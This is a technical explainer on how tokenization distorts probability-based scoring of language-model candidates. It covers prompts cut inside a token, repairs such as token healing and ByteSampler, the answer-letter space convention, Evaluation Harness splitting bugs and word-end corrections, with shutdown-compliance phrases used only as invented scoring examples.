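Suppose the removed text is " a", which is normally a single token. The model could generate it as that token or as a bare space followed by "a". Say the hypothetical probabilities are 20% for " a" and 5% for the bare space. Among the matching options, the bare space then has a share of 5 out of 25, or 20%. If it is sampled, the next token has to be "a", because nothing else matches. But the model gives "a" almost no probability after a bare space, since the tokenizer would have used " a", so the true share of this path is close to zero. Token alignment leaves it at 20% because it forces the "a" without taking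 into account how improbable it was. When this path is sampled, the model has to continue from a token sequence unlike anything in its training data.

### Adding up every sequence that fits

The exact methods avoid this error by multiplying in the probability of every token, including those the prompt's text forces. They start from what Vieira and colleagues call a covering. The covering of a text is the set of token sequences that spell the whole text, possibly running past its end, but would fall short of the end without their last token. In the invented example, the covering of "the assistant comp" includes the sequences that end in " complied", " completed" and " comp".

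Any output that begins with the text starts with exactly one sequence from the covering, namely the output's tokens up to and including the one that reaches the end of the text. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences in the covering therefore counts each such output once and gives the prefix probability.

To predict the next character, a program can compute the prefix probability of the text with each possible character added, and divide each result by the prefix probability of the text alone. In the two-letter language from the previous section, an A follows an A 70% of the time. The covering of the text "A" contains the tokens "A" and "AA". Of the outputs that begin with the letter A, 70% start with the token "AA" and 30% with the token "A". The prefix probability of "AA" divided by that of "A" is therefore 0.7, which is correct.

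The same calculation works on a trained model with a less predictable tokenizer. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* trained a model on text from a similar two-letter source, in which B follows A 40% of the time. Half of the sequences were tokenized with the token "AA" and half without it. After the tokens "B" and "A", the model gave B a probability of 57%. Random tokenization had reduced the distortion but not removed it. Summing over the covering gave 40.5%.

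The covering of "Hello, worl" under GPT-2's vocabulary has 36,608 sequences, although the one that uses " world" has 98.2% of the total probability. For random 100-character passages, Hayase and colleagues estimate that a full calculation would require the model to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens on average, so all practical methods leave some sequences out.

### What each method leaves out

Vieira and colleagues use beam summing, which works through the text one character at a time and keeps only the K most probable partial sequences, where the user chooses K. (Sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token count as one.) The computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. Non-canonical sequences are kept if they are probable enough. A larger K gives a more accurate result, but on the four models they tested, the error barely fell beyond K = 8. They expect models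 trained with random tokenization to need a larger K, since such models spread their probability over more sequences.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* excludes non-canonical sequences instead, which makes the search much smaller. In a canonical sequence, the tokens before the last one must be the canonical tokenization of the text they cover, and that text has only one. The program therefore works backwards from the end of the prompt. At each position, it tokenizes all the text to the left and looks for single tokens that begin with all the text to the right.

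The paper justifies leaving out the non-canonical sequences with a short proof. A perfect model would give these sequences zero probability, so setting a real model's small probabilities for them to zero and rescaling the others either brings the model's predictions closer to the true distribution of tokens or leaves them equally close. The proof only concerns the accuracy of the predictions, so a researcher who studies what a particular model would write might still want to keep the non-canonical sequences, because the model can produce them.

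Hayase and colleagues also keep only canonical sequences. Their program, ByteSampler, arranges these sequences in a tree and cuts off branches that can't be canonical, using the previous section's rule that checking neighbouring pairs of tokens is enough. A byte-pair encoding tokenizer needs to look only a limited distance ahead to settle each token, so the sequences in the tree differ only in their last few tokens. The extra work therefore stays about the same no matter how long the prompt is.

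ByteSampler also handles the rules that split text into chunks before merging. In OLMo 2's tokenizer, for example, two spaces at the end of a text become one double-space token, but they become two single-space tokens if a zero follows. Two single-space tokens are thus non-canonical on their own but canonical at the start of a longer sequence. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* assumes that this can't happen, an assumption that holds for the tokenizers of Llama 2 and Mistral but not for most newer ones.

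Hayase and colleagues compared how many tokens a model has to process for a random passage of 100 characters:

| Method | What it leaves out | Tokens processed | Suitable tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 23.5 | Any |
| Full covering | Nothing | 2 × 10³⁰ | Any |
| Beam summing | Improbable sequences | Not measured; grows with K | Any, in principle |
| *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* | Non-canonical sequences | 73.0, or 25.6 if the program stores and reuses earlier results | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi |
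| ByteSampler | Non-canonical sequences | 24.2 | Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 |

Neither of the last two methods supports the tokenizers of Gemma or Kimi K2.

Hayase and colleagues also ran ByteSampler and beam summing on the same small Llama 3 model. ByteSampler processed 620 bytes per second, while beam summing processed 118 with K = 3 and 4.7 with K = 128. With K = 1, beam summing was somewhat faster, at 153, but its error rate was 25.6%, compared with about 1.4% for the larger values of K. The speed difference is greatest for long prompts. With a prompt of 1,000 bytes and 100 bytes to generate, ByteSampler took 3 seconds and beam summing with K = 3 took 30.

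To score completions, a program needs only one prefix probability for the prompt and one for each full text, and it doesn't have to generate anything. ByteSampler can compute a prefix probability with no more computation than it needs to repair a prompt. Some models, such as those in the Yi series, don't provide a probability for the first token of a text, so nobody can compute the prefix probability of a whole prompt. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* avoids this problem for tokenizers that always split at spaces. With these tokenizers, all the sequences in a covering share the same tokens up to the start of the last word. The probability of those tokens cancels out of the ratio, so the program can start at the last word and treat everything before it as fixed.

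### Tests with random cuts

Hayase and colleagues also tested the repair in the random-cut experiment from the previous section. They report results in bits per character, which measure how badly a model predicts the next character (lower is better, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

| Method | English, OLMo 2 1B | Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, no repair | 6.94 | 5.47 |
| Characters, ByteSampler | 0.87 | 3.43 |
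| Tokens, clean cut | 0.85 | 3.50 |

In English, the repair raises the log-probability of the next character by an average of 4.2 nats, almost to the level of the original model. The remaining difference of 0.02 bits is too small to matter in most comparisons, and in Chinese the difference is reversed. The token-level figures also depend on an average number of characters per token, so they aren't precise enough to support conclusions about such small differences.

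This experiment scores only the first character after the cut, so the 4.2 nats are an average error per cut and do not accumulate with each character of a candidate.

Token healing and token alignment don't easily give a probability for the next character, so Hayase and colleagues compared them with ByteSampler by how often each method's prediction was correct:

| Method | English, OLMo 2 1B | Chinese, Qwen3 1.7B |
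|---|---|---|
| No repair | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Token healing (removes 1 token) | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Token alignment, 2 tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| Token alignment, 4 tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

Token healing achieves most of the improvement. Removing two tokens is better than removing one, but removing four is slightly worse than removing two. Hayase and colleagues think that the model often spells the removed text with unusual tokens, which makes its later predictions worse. The bare-space example shows the same distortion.

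### Tests with natural cuts

Xu and colleagues tested the repairs with Qwen3-32B on the repetition task from the previous section. The first two rows of the table repeat the earlier results for comparison.

| Prompt | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut inside a token, no repair | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Cut moved back to a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Cut inside a token, token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
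| Cut inside a token, ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ByteSampler got every case right and needed only 0.65 to 1.17 extra runs of the model per prompt. It even did better than moving the cut back, because it keeps all of the prompt's text. If the prompt stops after "Stein", ByteSampler considers only continuations that begin with "Stein", whereas a prompt that stops earlier also allows others.

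In Chinese and code, token healing does better than moving the cut back, probably because it also keeps the removed text. In German it does worse. Healing always removes one token, but the nearest token boundary that the prompt shares with the full text can be further back.

Xu and colleagues measured only whether the model's continuation was correct, because probabilities are harder to calculate with the two repairs. In a copying task, the right continuation should have nearly all of the probability, so a method could get probabilities wrong by a factor of two or three and still score 100%. The bits-per-character results are better evidence for someone who wants accurate margins, even though the cuts in that experiment were less natural.

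How much the choice of repair matters depends on the task, and in one test of code completion a simple repair did nearly as well as the exact method. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* tested CodeLlama-7B on filling gaps in Python programs, where the text before the gap could stop inside a token. Without a repair, 45.0% of the model's first attempts worked. Token healing and token alignment raised this to about 63%, and the exact method raised it to 63.9%.

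### Token healing as a scoring method

Vieira and colleagues tested token healing as a way to compute probabilities. For each of the first 4,000 bytes in a collection of Wikipedia articles, they healed the preceding text and used it to predict the byte. The table shows the results in bits per byte, with beam summing at K = 8 for comparison.

| Model | Token healing | Beam summing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.13 | 0.64 |
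| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.12 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 2.20 | 0.56 |

For Llama 3.2 1B, healing after every byte lowers a candidate's score by about 1.5 bits, or 1 nat, per byte. At that rate, a ten-byte candidate would score about 10 nats too low and a longer one would lose even more, so this is a bad way to compare candidates.

The damage should be much smaller if a researcher heals the prompt only once, at the cut, and then scores the rest of the candidate in ordinary tokens. Healing after every byte creates a new cut inside almost every word, and at any of these cuts, removing one token may not be enough. None of these studies measured margins with a single healing step.

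Vieira and colleagues also report that beam summing assigns text a higher probability than ordinary token-level scoring does. With Llama 3.2 1B, the canonical tokenization alone gave 0.76 bits per byte, compared with 0.64 for beam summing. They attribute the improvement to non-canonical token sequences, which only beam summing includes.

This is hard to reconcile with Hayase and colleagues' results. ByteSampler leaves out non-canonical sequences, so it should do worse than beam summing by a similar amount, about 0.09 nats per byte. But when they ran both methods on 10,000 passages from OLMo 2's training data, both had an average loss of 0.986 ± 0.003 nats per byte. The two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hayase and colleagues' comparison is more useful for choosing between the methods because it tests them side by side on far more passages. It suggests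 that leaving out non-canonical sequences changes the average prediction very little on ordinary text, though the effect on a few unusual candidates could still be large.

### When the cut was already clean

A good repair should also leave correct results alone. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* tested this on two benchmarks that score candidates by probability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks. The paper compares the accuracy of ordinary token-level scores with that of byte-level scores:

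| Model | MMLU, tokens | MMLU, bytes | PIQA, tokens | PIQA, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4% | 45.7% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 62.1% | 62.1% | 80.1% | 80.3% |

The largest difference in accuracy is 0.3 percentage points. For English tests like these, converting a model to bytes is not worth the trouble if the prompts already end on token boundaries. But accuracy changes only when a different candidate scores highest, so these figures don't rule out small shifts in the margins between candidates.

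### Beyond spelling

The same idea can combine texts that differ in more than their tokens. *Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) extends coverings to any change of text that a finite-state transducer can make. A finite-state transducer is a simple machine that reads a text symbol by symbol and writes out another. For example, it can turn capitals into lower-case letters or divide text into words according to a linguist's rules.

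The method finds the probability of "hello" in any capitalization by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that become "hello" when the transducer lower-cases them. In a disposition comparison, a researcher could use this to count "Refused", "refused" and "REFUSED" as the same answer, instead of scoring only one spelling.

Some transformations complicate the sum because later characters can change the output for earlier ones. The paper's example is a rule that replaces "bad" with "ungood". A text that begins with "ba" still begins with "ba" after the replacement, unless its next letter is "d". A program therefore can't add the whole prefix probability of "ba", which includes texts that begin with "bad". Instead, the method separates beginnings that count whatever follows from texts that count only if they end there. As with ordinary coverings, an exact calculation can take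 a great deal of computation, but Snæbjarnarson and colleagues report that an approximation gives good estimates with a fraction of it.

A transducer can merge different forms of the same words, but it can't practically recognise every sentence that amounts to a refusal, so the researcher still has to choose which wordings to score.

Byte-level probabilities also give models with different tokenizers a common unit. Hayase and colleagues used this to average the next-byte predictions of three small models, and suggest using it for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. For scoring, a researcher can compute the probability that each of two models assigns to the same text after the same prompt, without either tokenizer imposing its own boundary where the prompt ends.

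## The space before the answer

Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters. A space normally comes between the colon and the letter, so the researcher has to put it either in the candidate or at the end of the prompt. The full text is "Answer: D" in both cases, but the tokens differ:

| Prompt ends in | Candidate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
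| "Answer:" | " D" | "Answer", ":", " D" |
| "Answer: " | "D" | "Answer", ":", " ", "D" |

In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, " D" is token 423 and "D" is token 35. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) found that the choice between the version with the space and the one without usually changed a model's accuracy by one or two percentage points, but in the worst case by almost 12.

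### The case for each convention

The argument for scoring " D" is that the tokenizer produces this token when it processes the full text. A stranded space, one left alone at the end of the prompt, is a case of the partial token problem because it would normally share a token with the letter. In Llama 3.1, a lone space also suggests that a number comes next. The tokenizer joins spaces to letters but not to digits, so in training a lone space often came before a number and hardly ever before a letter.

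The argument for scoring "D" without a space is that it is the same token as the letter in the list of options, where each option starts on a new line with a bare letter, as in "D. Oxide". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found some support for this when they compared Llama 3.1's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. On their similarity measure, identical embeddings score 1. The token " D" scores about 0.6 against the "D" in the option list, while a wrong letter with a space scores about 0.2. Without spaces, the right letter scores 1.0 and a wrong one about 0.3. The bare letters are therefore easier to tell apart, which might help a model that is unsure between two options.

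Published papers differ on where they put the space. The original MMLU paper (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) and *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Chujie Zheng and colleagues) score the letter together with its space. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues) leaves the space in the prompt, as do two 2024 papers by Wang and colleagues. The two Wang papers study mismatches between the letter a model assigns the highest probability and the answer it writes out, and the position of the space could affect how many mismatches appear.

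Evaluation programs also differ in how they treat the space. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness puts it in the candidate. Hugging Face's Lighteval treats it differently for different datasets, so even two Lighteval scores may follow different conventions.

### How the experiment worked

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights, from GPT Neo 2.7B to Qwen 2.5 72B, on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. For each question, they rescaled the model's scores for the four letters into probabilities that add up to 100% and counted the most probable letter as the answer. For the assistant models, they put "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, so the same choice about the space applied to them too.

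They used McNemar's test to check whether a gain could be due to chance. The test excludes questions that a model gets right under both conventions or wrong under both. It determines whether the questions answered correctly only with " D" outnumber those answered correctly only with "D" by more than chance would explain.

They also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and took a weighted average of the mismatch in each bin:

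ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Calibration matters for anyone who uses margins, because a margin depends on the probabilities themselves and not just on which candidate comes first.

These are some of the results on MMLU, with no example questions in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
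|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82% | 74.62% | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17% | 71.31% | 2.18 | 0.91 |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65% | 24.39% | 12.00 | 4.05 |

All 15 models did better with " D", and the gain was statistically significant for all but Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B. Most of the gains are small, though, with an average of about 1 percentage point and a maximum of 2.46 for Llama 3.1 8B. With 14,042 questions, even a tiny gain can be significant. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's gain of 0.29 points amounts to a net of about 41 more correct answers. GPT Neo's gain is also significant, although under both conventions the model scores below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

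The top model also changes. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads by 0.38 points with "D", and Qwen 2.5 72B leads by 0.64 points with " D". The two are nearly tied in both cases, so a small change in the test was likely to swap them.

Calibration improved for 12 of the 15 models. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error fell to less than a quarter of its earlier value, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell to about a fifth. Calibration got worse for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and slightly worse for Qwen 2.5 7B, so scoring " D" doesn't guarantee better probabilities.

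### Where the 11-point difference comes from

The headline gain of 11.7 points comes from one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, on one of five other datasets. The text of *Mind the Gap* gives the dataset as HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. The full results in the appendix show a gain of exactly that size on TruthfulQA, so the text may name the wrong dataset.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common falsehoods. It is the closest of the six datasets to a test of dispositions, because a model can fail it by repeating a popular myth. All 15 models scored higher on it with " D", by a median of 1.9 points, but the gains varied widely:

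| Model | TruthfulQA, "D" | TruthfulQA, " D" | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.6% | 67.4% | 9.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.2% | 64.9% | 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.8% | 63.3% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 46.0% | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 45.0% | 45.4% | 0.4 |

Suppose a researcher compares the two Qwen 2.5 models to find out whether larger models are more truthful. The 72-billion-parameter model beats the 7-billion-parameter one by only 2.5 points with "D", which suggests that size matters little, but by 11.7 points with " D".

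The gains aren't large on every dataset. On ARC Challenge, the set of harder science questions, Qwen 2.5 72B only went from 95.6% to 95.8%, since it had little room to improve. A small shift in probability can change the answer much more easily on a test where the model is often unsure. That could be a problem for disposition tests, which often use questions with no obvious answer.

### Changes to the prompt

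The difference survives most changes to the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran these tests on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU:

| Prompt | "D" | " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Five example questions with answers | 63.90% | 65.78% |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 69.64% | 70.11% |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.07% | 64.18% |
| A space before each letter in the option list | 61.89% | 63.25% |
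| Options before the question | 44.52% | 48.02% |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.21% | 62.21% |

The five example questions used the same convention as the final answer. With "D", the prompt contained five cases of a lone space followed by a bare letter, and the model still did worse. When the model reasoned step by step first, the difference in accuracy shrank to 0.47 points and was no longer significant, though calibration error still fell from 6.36 to 3.75. After step-by-step reasoning, one letter is usually much more probable than the others, so a small shift in probability can't change the answer.

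The version with a space before each letter in the option list tests the argument about matching tokens, because " D" then matches the list and "D" doesn't. If matching mattered much, accuracy should have risen with " D" and fallen with "D", but both changed slightly in the opposite direction. Matching the option list therefore seems to matter less than using the token that normally follows the colon.

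The position of the space makes no difference with numbers because the tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. "Answer: 4" has the same tokens wherever the researcher puts the space. This makes the numbered version a useful check that the differences elsewhere come from the tokens and not from something else in the test program. But switching to numbers wouldn't fix the problem for every model, because some tokenizers, such as GPT-2's, can join a space to a digit.

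The paper describes the space as having a larger effect than other changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the options. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is true of shuffling. Accuracy varied by about 1 point over six orders of the options with the space convention fixed, while switching the convention changed it by 1.5 to 2.5 points. But putting the options before the question lowered accuracy by about 16 points.

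The effect also appears in languages other than English. The same model gained 2.3 points on the German version of MMLU, 2.5 on the Spanish, 3.1 on the French, 3.7 on the Hindi and 4.3 on the Chinese.

### Letters lose less than words might

A point or two is much less than the damage in Xu and colleagues' experiments with prompts cut inside a token, probably because the letters are compared only with each other. A stranded space makes all four letters less probable, but rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 100% removes any penalty they share, so only differences between their penalties can change the answer.

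Candidates made of words may not share the penalty so evenly. Suppose the vocabulary in the invented example has a bare token for "refused" but none for "complied", which the tokenizer splits into "comp" and "lied". If the space moves to the end of the prompt, both candidates start with an unusual token, but only "complied" also gets an extra token. The margin could then change by much more than it does between two letters. *Mind the Gap* tested only option labels, so it doesn't show how large this change would be.

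Higher accuracy on a knowledge test is a good reason to prefer one convention, but a disposition test usually has no right answer, so a researcher can't use its scores to choose between conventions. A convention isn't more accurate just because it makes a model look more honest. The better argument for putting the space in the candidate is that this produces the canonical tokenization, the one the model saw in training. Results on knowledge tests support this argument.

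### How the Evaluation Harness splits the text

The Evaluation Harness makes this choice automatically, in a function that divides each text into prompt tokens and candidate tokens. A programmer known as daniellepintz (2024) and the technology company Huawei (2024) both included the function in code that connects other models to the harness, and the two copies follow the same steps:

1. Remove any spaces from the end of the prompt and put them at the start of the candidate.
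2. Join the prompt and the candidate and tokenize the whole text.
3. Tokenize the prompt on its own and count its tokens.
4. Skip that many tokens at the start of the whole sequence. The rest are the candidate's tokens.

The program then scores the tokens from step 4 as a continuation of the tokens from step 3.

This is what happens with the invented example, in which "Asked to shut down, the assistant" is seven tokens:

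| Prompt ends in | Candidate | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in whole text | Tokens scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "assistant" | " complied." | 7 | 9 | " complied", "." |
| "assistant " | "complied." | 7 | 9 | " complied", "." |
| "assistant comp" | "lained." | 8 | 10 | "lained", "." |
| "assistant comp" | "lied." | 8 | 9 | "." |
| "assistant comp" | "lied" | 8 | 8 | none |

In the first row, the prompt and candidate are divided at a token boundary, and the function gives the right tokens. In the second row, the prompt has a trailing space, which step 1 moves to the candidate, so the score is the same as in the first row. A researcher who writes "Answer: " with a space, intending to score the bare letter, therefore still gets a score for " D". Anyone who wants to compare the two conventions has to bypass the function.

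The function fails when the prompt ends inside a token. When the completion is "lied.", the eighth token of the whole text is " complied", but the eighth token of the prompt on its own is " comp". Step 4 skips eight tokens and leaves only the full stop. The model therefore gets "the assistant comp.", without the letters "lied", and the program reports the probability of the full stop as the score for "lied."

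The resulting score can look normal. Suppose the model assigns a log probability of −3.0 nats (5%) to a full stop after "comp" and −1.3 nats to a full stop after either complete verb. The harness then scores "lied." at −3.0 and "lained." at −1.0 − 1.3 = −2.3, for a margin of −0.7 instead of the correct 2.0. A careful researcher might notice the margin of −7.5 that came from tokenizing the two pieces separately, but −0.7 looks like an ordinary close result.

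Longer candidates can lose even more of their text. The prompt " natural language processin" has four tokens, and adding the candidate "g is hard" brings the total to five. Only " hard" remains of the candidate, and the model scores it after "natural language processin".

If no tokens remain, as with "lied", both copies of the code stop with an error, which is useful because it reveals the bad cut. Scoring the last token of the whole text, with everything before it as the prompt, would avoid the error, but the program would then score " complied" after "the assistant", at −4.2, and "lained" after "the assistant comp", at −1.0. These scores start from different prompts, so their difference isn't a margin.

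The program could catch all of these failures by checking that the tokens of the whole text begin with the tokens of the prompt. The check is simple because the program already has both sequences. If the check fails, the researcher can move the cut or use one of the repairs from the previous section, such as token healing.

### Line breaks and double spaces

Step 1 removes line breaks and tabs as well as spaces. This helps with the GPT-2 example where two line breaks become one token at the end of a text but two tokens before a word. The function moves both line breaks to the candidate and tokenizes them together with the word that follows, so the mismatch disappears. Every candidate's score now includes the line breaks, so the extra terms cancel out of the margin.

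With some newer tokenizers, the same step causes an error. Llama 3's tokenizer can merge a full stop and the line breaks after it into one token. Suppose a prompt ends in a full stop and a blank line, and the candidate is "I refuse". Step 1 moves the line breaks to the candidate, so the shortened prompt ends in a plain full stop. In the whole text, the full stop and the line breaks are one token. The shortened prompt therefore has as many tokens as the part of the whole text before "I", and step 4 keeps only "I" and " refuse". The model then gets the full stop followed directly by "I", without the blank line.

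Every candidate loses the same blank line, so the error may largely cancel out of the margin, but the researcher is no longer testing the prompt they wrote. Prompts that end in a question or instruction followed by a blank line are common in disposition tests. The check described above would detect this error too.

Researchers can also add a space by accident. EleutherAI's *Your First Task*, a guide to writing tests for the harness, explains that the program inserts a space between the prompt and the answer by default and warns against adding another. If a researcher ends the prompt with "Answer: " anyway, the full text has two spaces before the letter. The function moves both to the candidate but removes neither, so the model scores a text with an extra space.

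### Tokenizers that add their own space

Some tokenizers add a space to the start of any text they receive. Hugging Face describes Llama 2's tokenizer as a byte-pair encoding model based on SentencePiece, a program that adds this space by default. These tokenizers give a word the same token at the start of a text as in the middle of a sentence.

The extra space causes trouble when a program tokenizes pieces of a text separately and joins the tokens afterwards. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* gives an example with an instruction marker that starts with an opening bracket. When a training program tokenized the marker by itself, the bracket became token 518, which includes a space. Another program joined the text before tokenizing it, and the bracket became token 29961, which has no space.

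Turning tokens back into text may not reveal an added space. Hugging Face explains that the tokenizer leaves out this space when the first token it decodes is the start of a word. A researcher who checks a candidate by printing its tokens could see the right word and miss that its token includes a space, so comparing token IDs is safer.

A program that tokenizes candidates on their own therefore has to check which kind of tokenizer it is using. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation* does this by tokenizing a space followed by the letter "a" and counting the tokens. A GPT-2-style tokenizer returns one token, so the program should put a space before each candidate. A SentencePiece tokenizer adds a second space and returns more than one token, so the program should leave the space out.

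The harness mostly avoids the issue because it tokenizes the prompt and the candidate together. Any space the tokenizer adds goes at the start of the prompt in both step 2 and step 3, so the token counts still match. When the prompt is empty, however, the harness has to tokenize the candidate alone, and it uses a special start or end marker as the prompt. In the 2024 copies, a tokenizer that adds its own start marker could produce two markers in a row, and the score would include the second one. The current lm-evaluation-harness documentation shows code that turns off the automatic marker and checks for a duplicate.

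That documentation still uses the pair-splitting function for every non-empty prompt. The release notes for version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, May 2026) list no change to it.

### Chat formats

EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* explains that the harness omits the default space between the prompt and the answer when it uses a chat format. The answer "blue" then comes directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model scores "blue" instead of " blue".

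This makes sense for a chat model, since replies in its training data normally start without a space, but it complicates comparisons between a base model and the assistant trained from it. If a researcher scores the base model in plain text and the assistant in its chat format, the first token of every candidate differs between the two models. A change in the margin could then come from the assistant training, the chat format or the different tokens.

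Researchers can also write the first words of the reply themselves. EleutherAI's example is "The answer is: ", which ends in a space. The pair-splitting function moves that space to the candidate, so the model scores " D" after the colon, as it would in plain text. If the researcher leaves out the space and the program doesn't add one, the text becomes "The answer is:D", which is unusual in ordinary writing.

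The harness handles these spaces differently from version to version. For version 0.4.10, Sutawika and colleagues list a fix to the space after such opening words in multiple-choice tests, and another for stray spaces at the start of text in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two researchers who run the same test on the same model may therefore score different tokens if they use different versions of the harness.

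## Where the candidate ends

Most tokenizers put a space in the same token as the word after it, so a candidate that ends in a word with no punctuation after it has no token that marks the word as finished. The score for " mat" is the probability that the token " mat" comes next. That probability includes texts where the word turns out to be "matron", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into " mat" and "ron".

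### Word probabilities that add up to more than one

The probabilities of all the words that could come next should add up to 1. In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler prove that multiplying token probabilities can break this rule. They use an imaginary model in which the next token is certain to be " mat" and the one after it is certain to be "ron". Multiplying token probabilities gives "mat" a probability of 1 and "matron" a probability of 1 × 1 = 1. These probabilities add up to 2, even though the model would always write "matron".

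The method counts a two-token word twice, once in full and once under its first token, and a three-token word three times. If the next token is certain to start a new word, the total therefore equals the average number of tokens in the model's next word.

Oh and Schuler illustrate the problem with "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". The first makes more sense, but the usual method can never give "matron" a higher probability than "mat", because it multiplies the probability of " mat" by the probability of "ron", which is at most 1. After "I was a mat", "ron" is very likely, so the next word in the second sentence, " in", gets a low probability. This lowers the candidate's score if the candidate runs to the end of the sentence, but not if it stops at "mat".

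### The correction

Oh and Schuler published a correction in 2024, and Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same one at about the same time:

P(word | context) = P(word's tokens | context) × P(a new word starts after it) ÷ P(a new word starts before it)

The multiplier for "mat" is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns, after " mat", to every token that begins with a space. Pimentel and Meister also include the end-of-text token, since a word can end because the text does. The divisor is the same sum taken just before the word, and it is needed because the corrected probability of the previous word already includes the space between the two.

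For the imaginary model, the multiplier after " mat" is 0, so "mat" gets a probability of 0 and "matron" gets 1. Oh and Schuler also prove that, in general, the corrected probabilities of all words add up to 1. Those of one-token words add up to the probability that the next word has exactly one token. The same is true of two-token words, three-token words and so on, and the probabilities of these token counts add up to 1.

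Pimentel and Meister trace the problem to where a tokenizer marks word boundaries. In the toy tokenizer of Sennrich and colleagues, the dot in "er·" shows that the word is finished, so multiplying the token probabilities gives the word's probability. With a leading-space tokenizer, only the next token shows whether the word has ended. Pimentel and Meister use the example "She saw the mark", with a vocabulary of ten tokens that includes "er" and "tion". Their correction removes the probability of "marker" and the non-word "marktion" from that of "mark".

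The calculation doesn't need another run of the model, but the Evaluation Harness leaves the candidate's last token out of the model's input. A researcher would have to keep that token and read the model's predictions for what comes after it.

### What the correction does to a margin

Two candidates after the same prompt have the same divisor, so it cancels out of the margin. If a candidate has several words, the factors between them cancel too, because the end of one word is the start of the next. Only the endings remain:

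corrected margin = margin + log P(preferred candidate ends) − log P(dispreferred candidate ends)

The correction lowers a candidate's score by 0.05 nats if the word has a 95% chance of ending where the candidate does, by 0.7 nats if the chance is 50%, and by 2.3 nats if it is 10%. It therefore matters most when one candidate is also a common beginning of longer words.

This effect reverses the order of the candidates in the following invented example. The prompt is "Told to delete the old files, the assistant showed", the preferred candidate is " care" and the dispreferred one is " haste". Suppose the tokenizer splits " carelessness" into " care" and "lessness", and the model gives "lessness" a probability of 70% after " care".

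| Candidate | Probability of its token | Probability that the word ends there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| " care" | 4.0% | 30% | 1.2% |
| " haste" | 2.0% | 95% | 1.9% |
| **Margin** | **0.69** | | **−0.46** |

Before the correction, care is twice as probable as haste, but afterwards haste is about 1.6 times as probable as care. Most of the original probability of " care" came from texts about carelessness. A divisor of 98% would raise the products to 1.22% and 1.94% but leave their ratio unchanged.

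### Which tokens end a word

Oh and Schuler treat a word as everything between two spaces, so "complied." is one word. A full stop has no leading space, so it doesn't count as the end of a word. In the running example, the model gives the full stop a probability of 27% after " complied". This version of the correction would lower the score of a bare " complied" by at least 0.3 nats, just because the sentence might end there.

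Pimentel and Meister point out that the list of word-starting tokens depends on what a researcher considers a word. The list can also include punctuation and endings such as "'s". This longer list suits most comparisons of dispositions better, since "complied." and "complied with the request" both show compliance.

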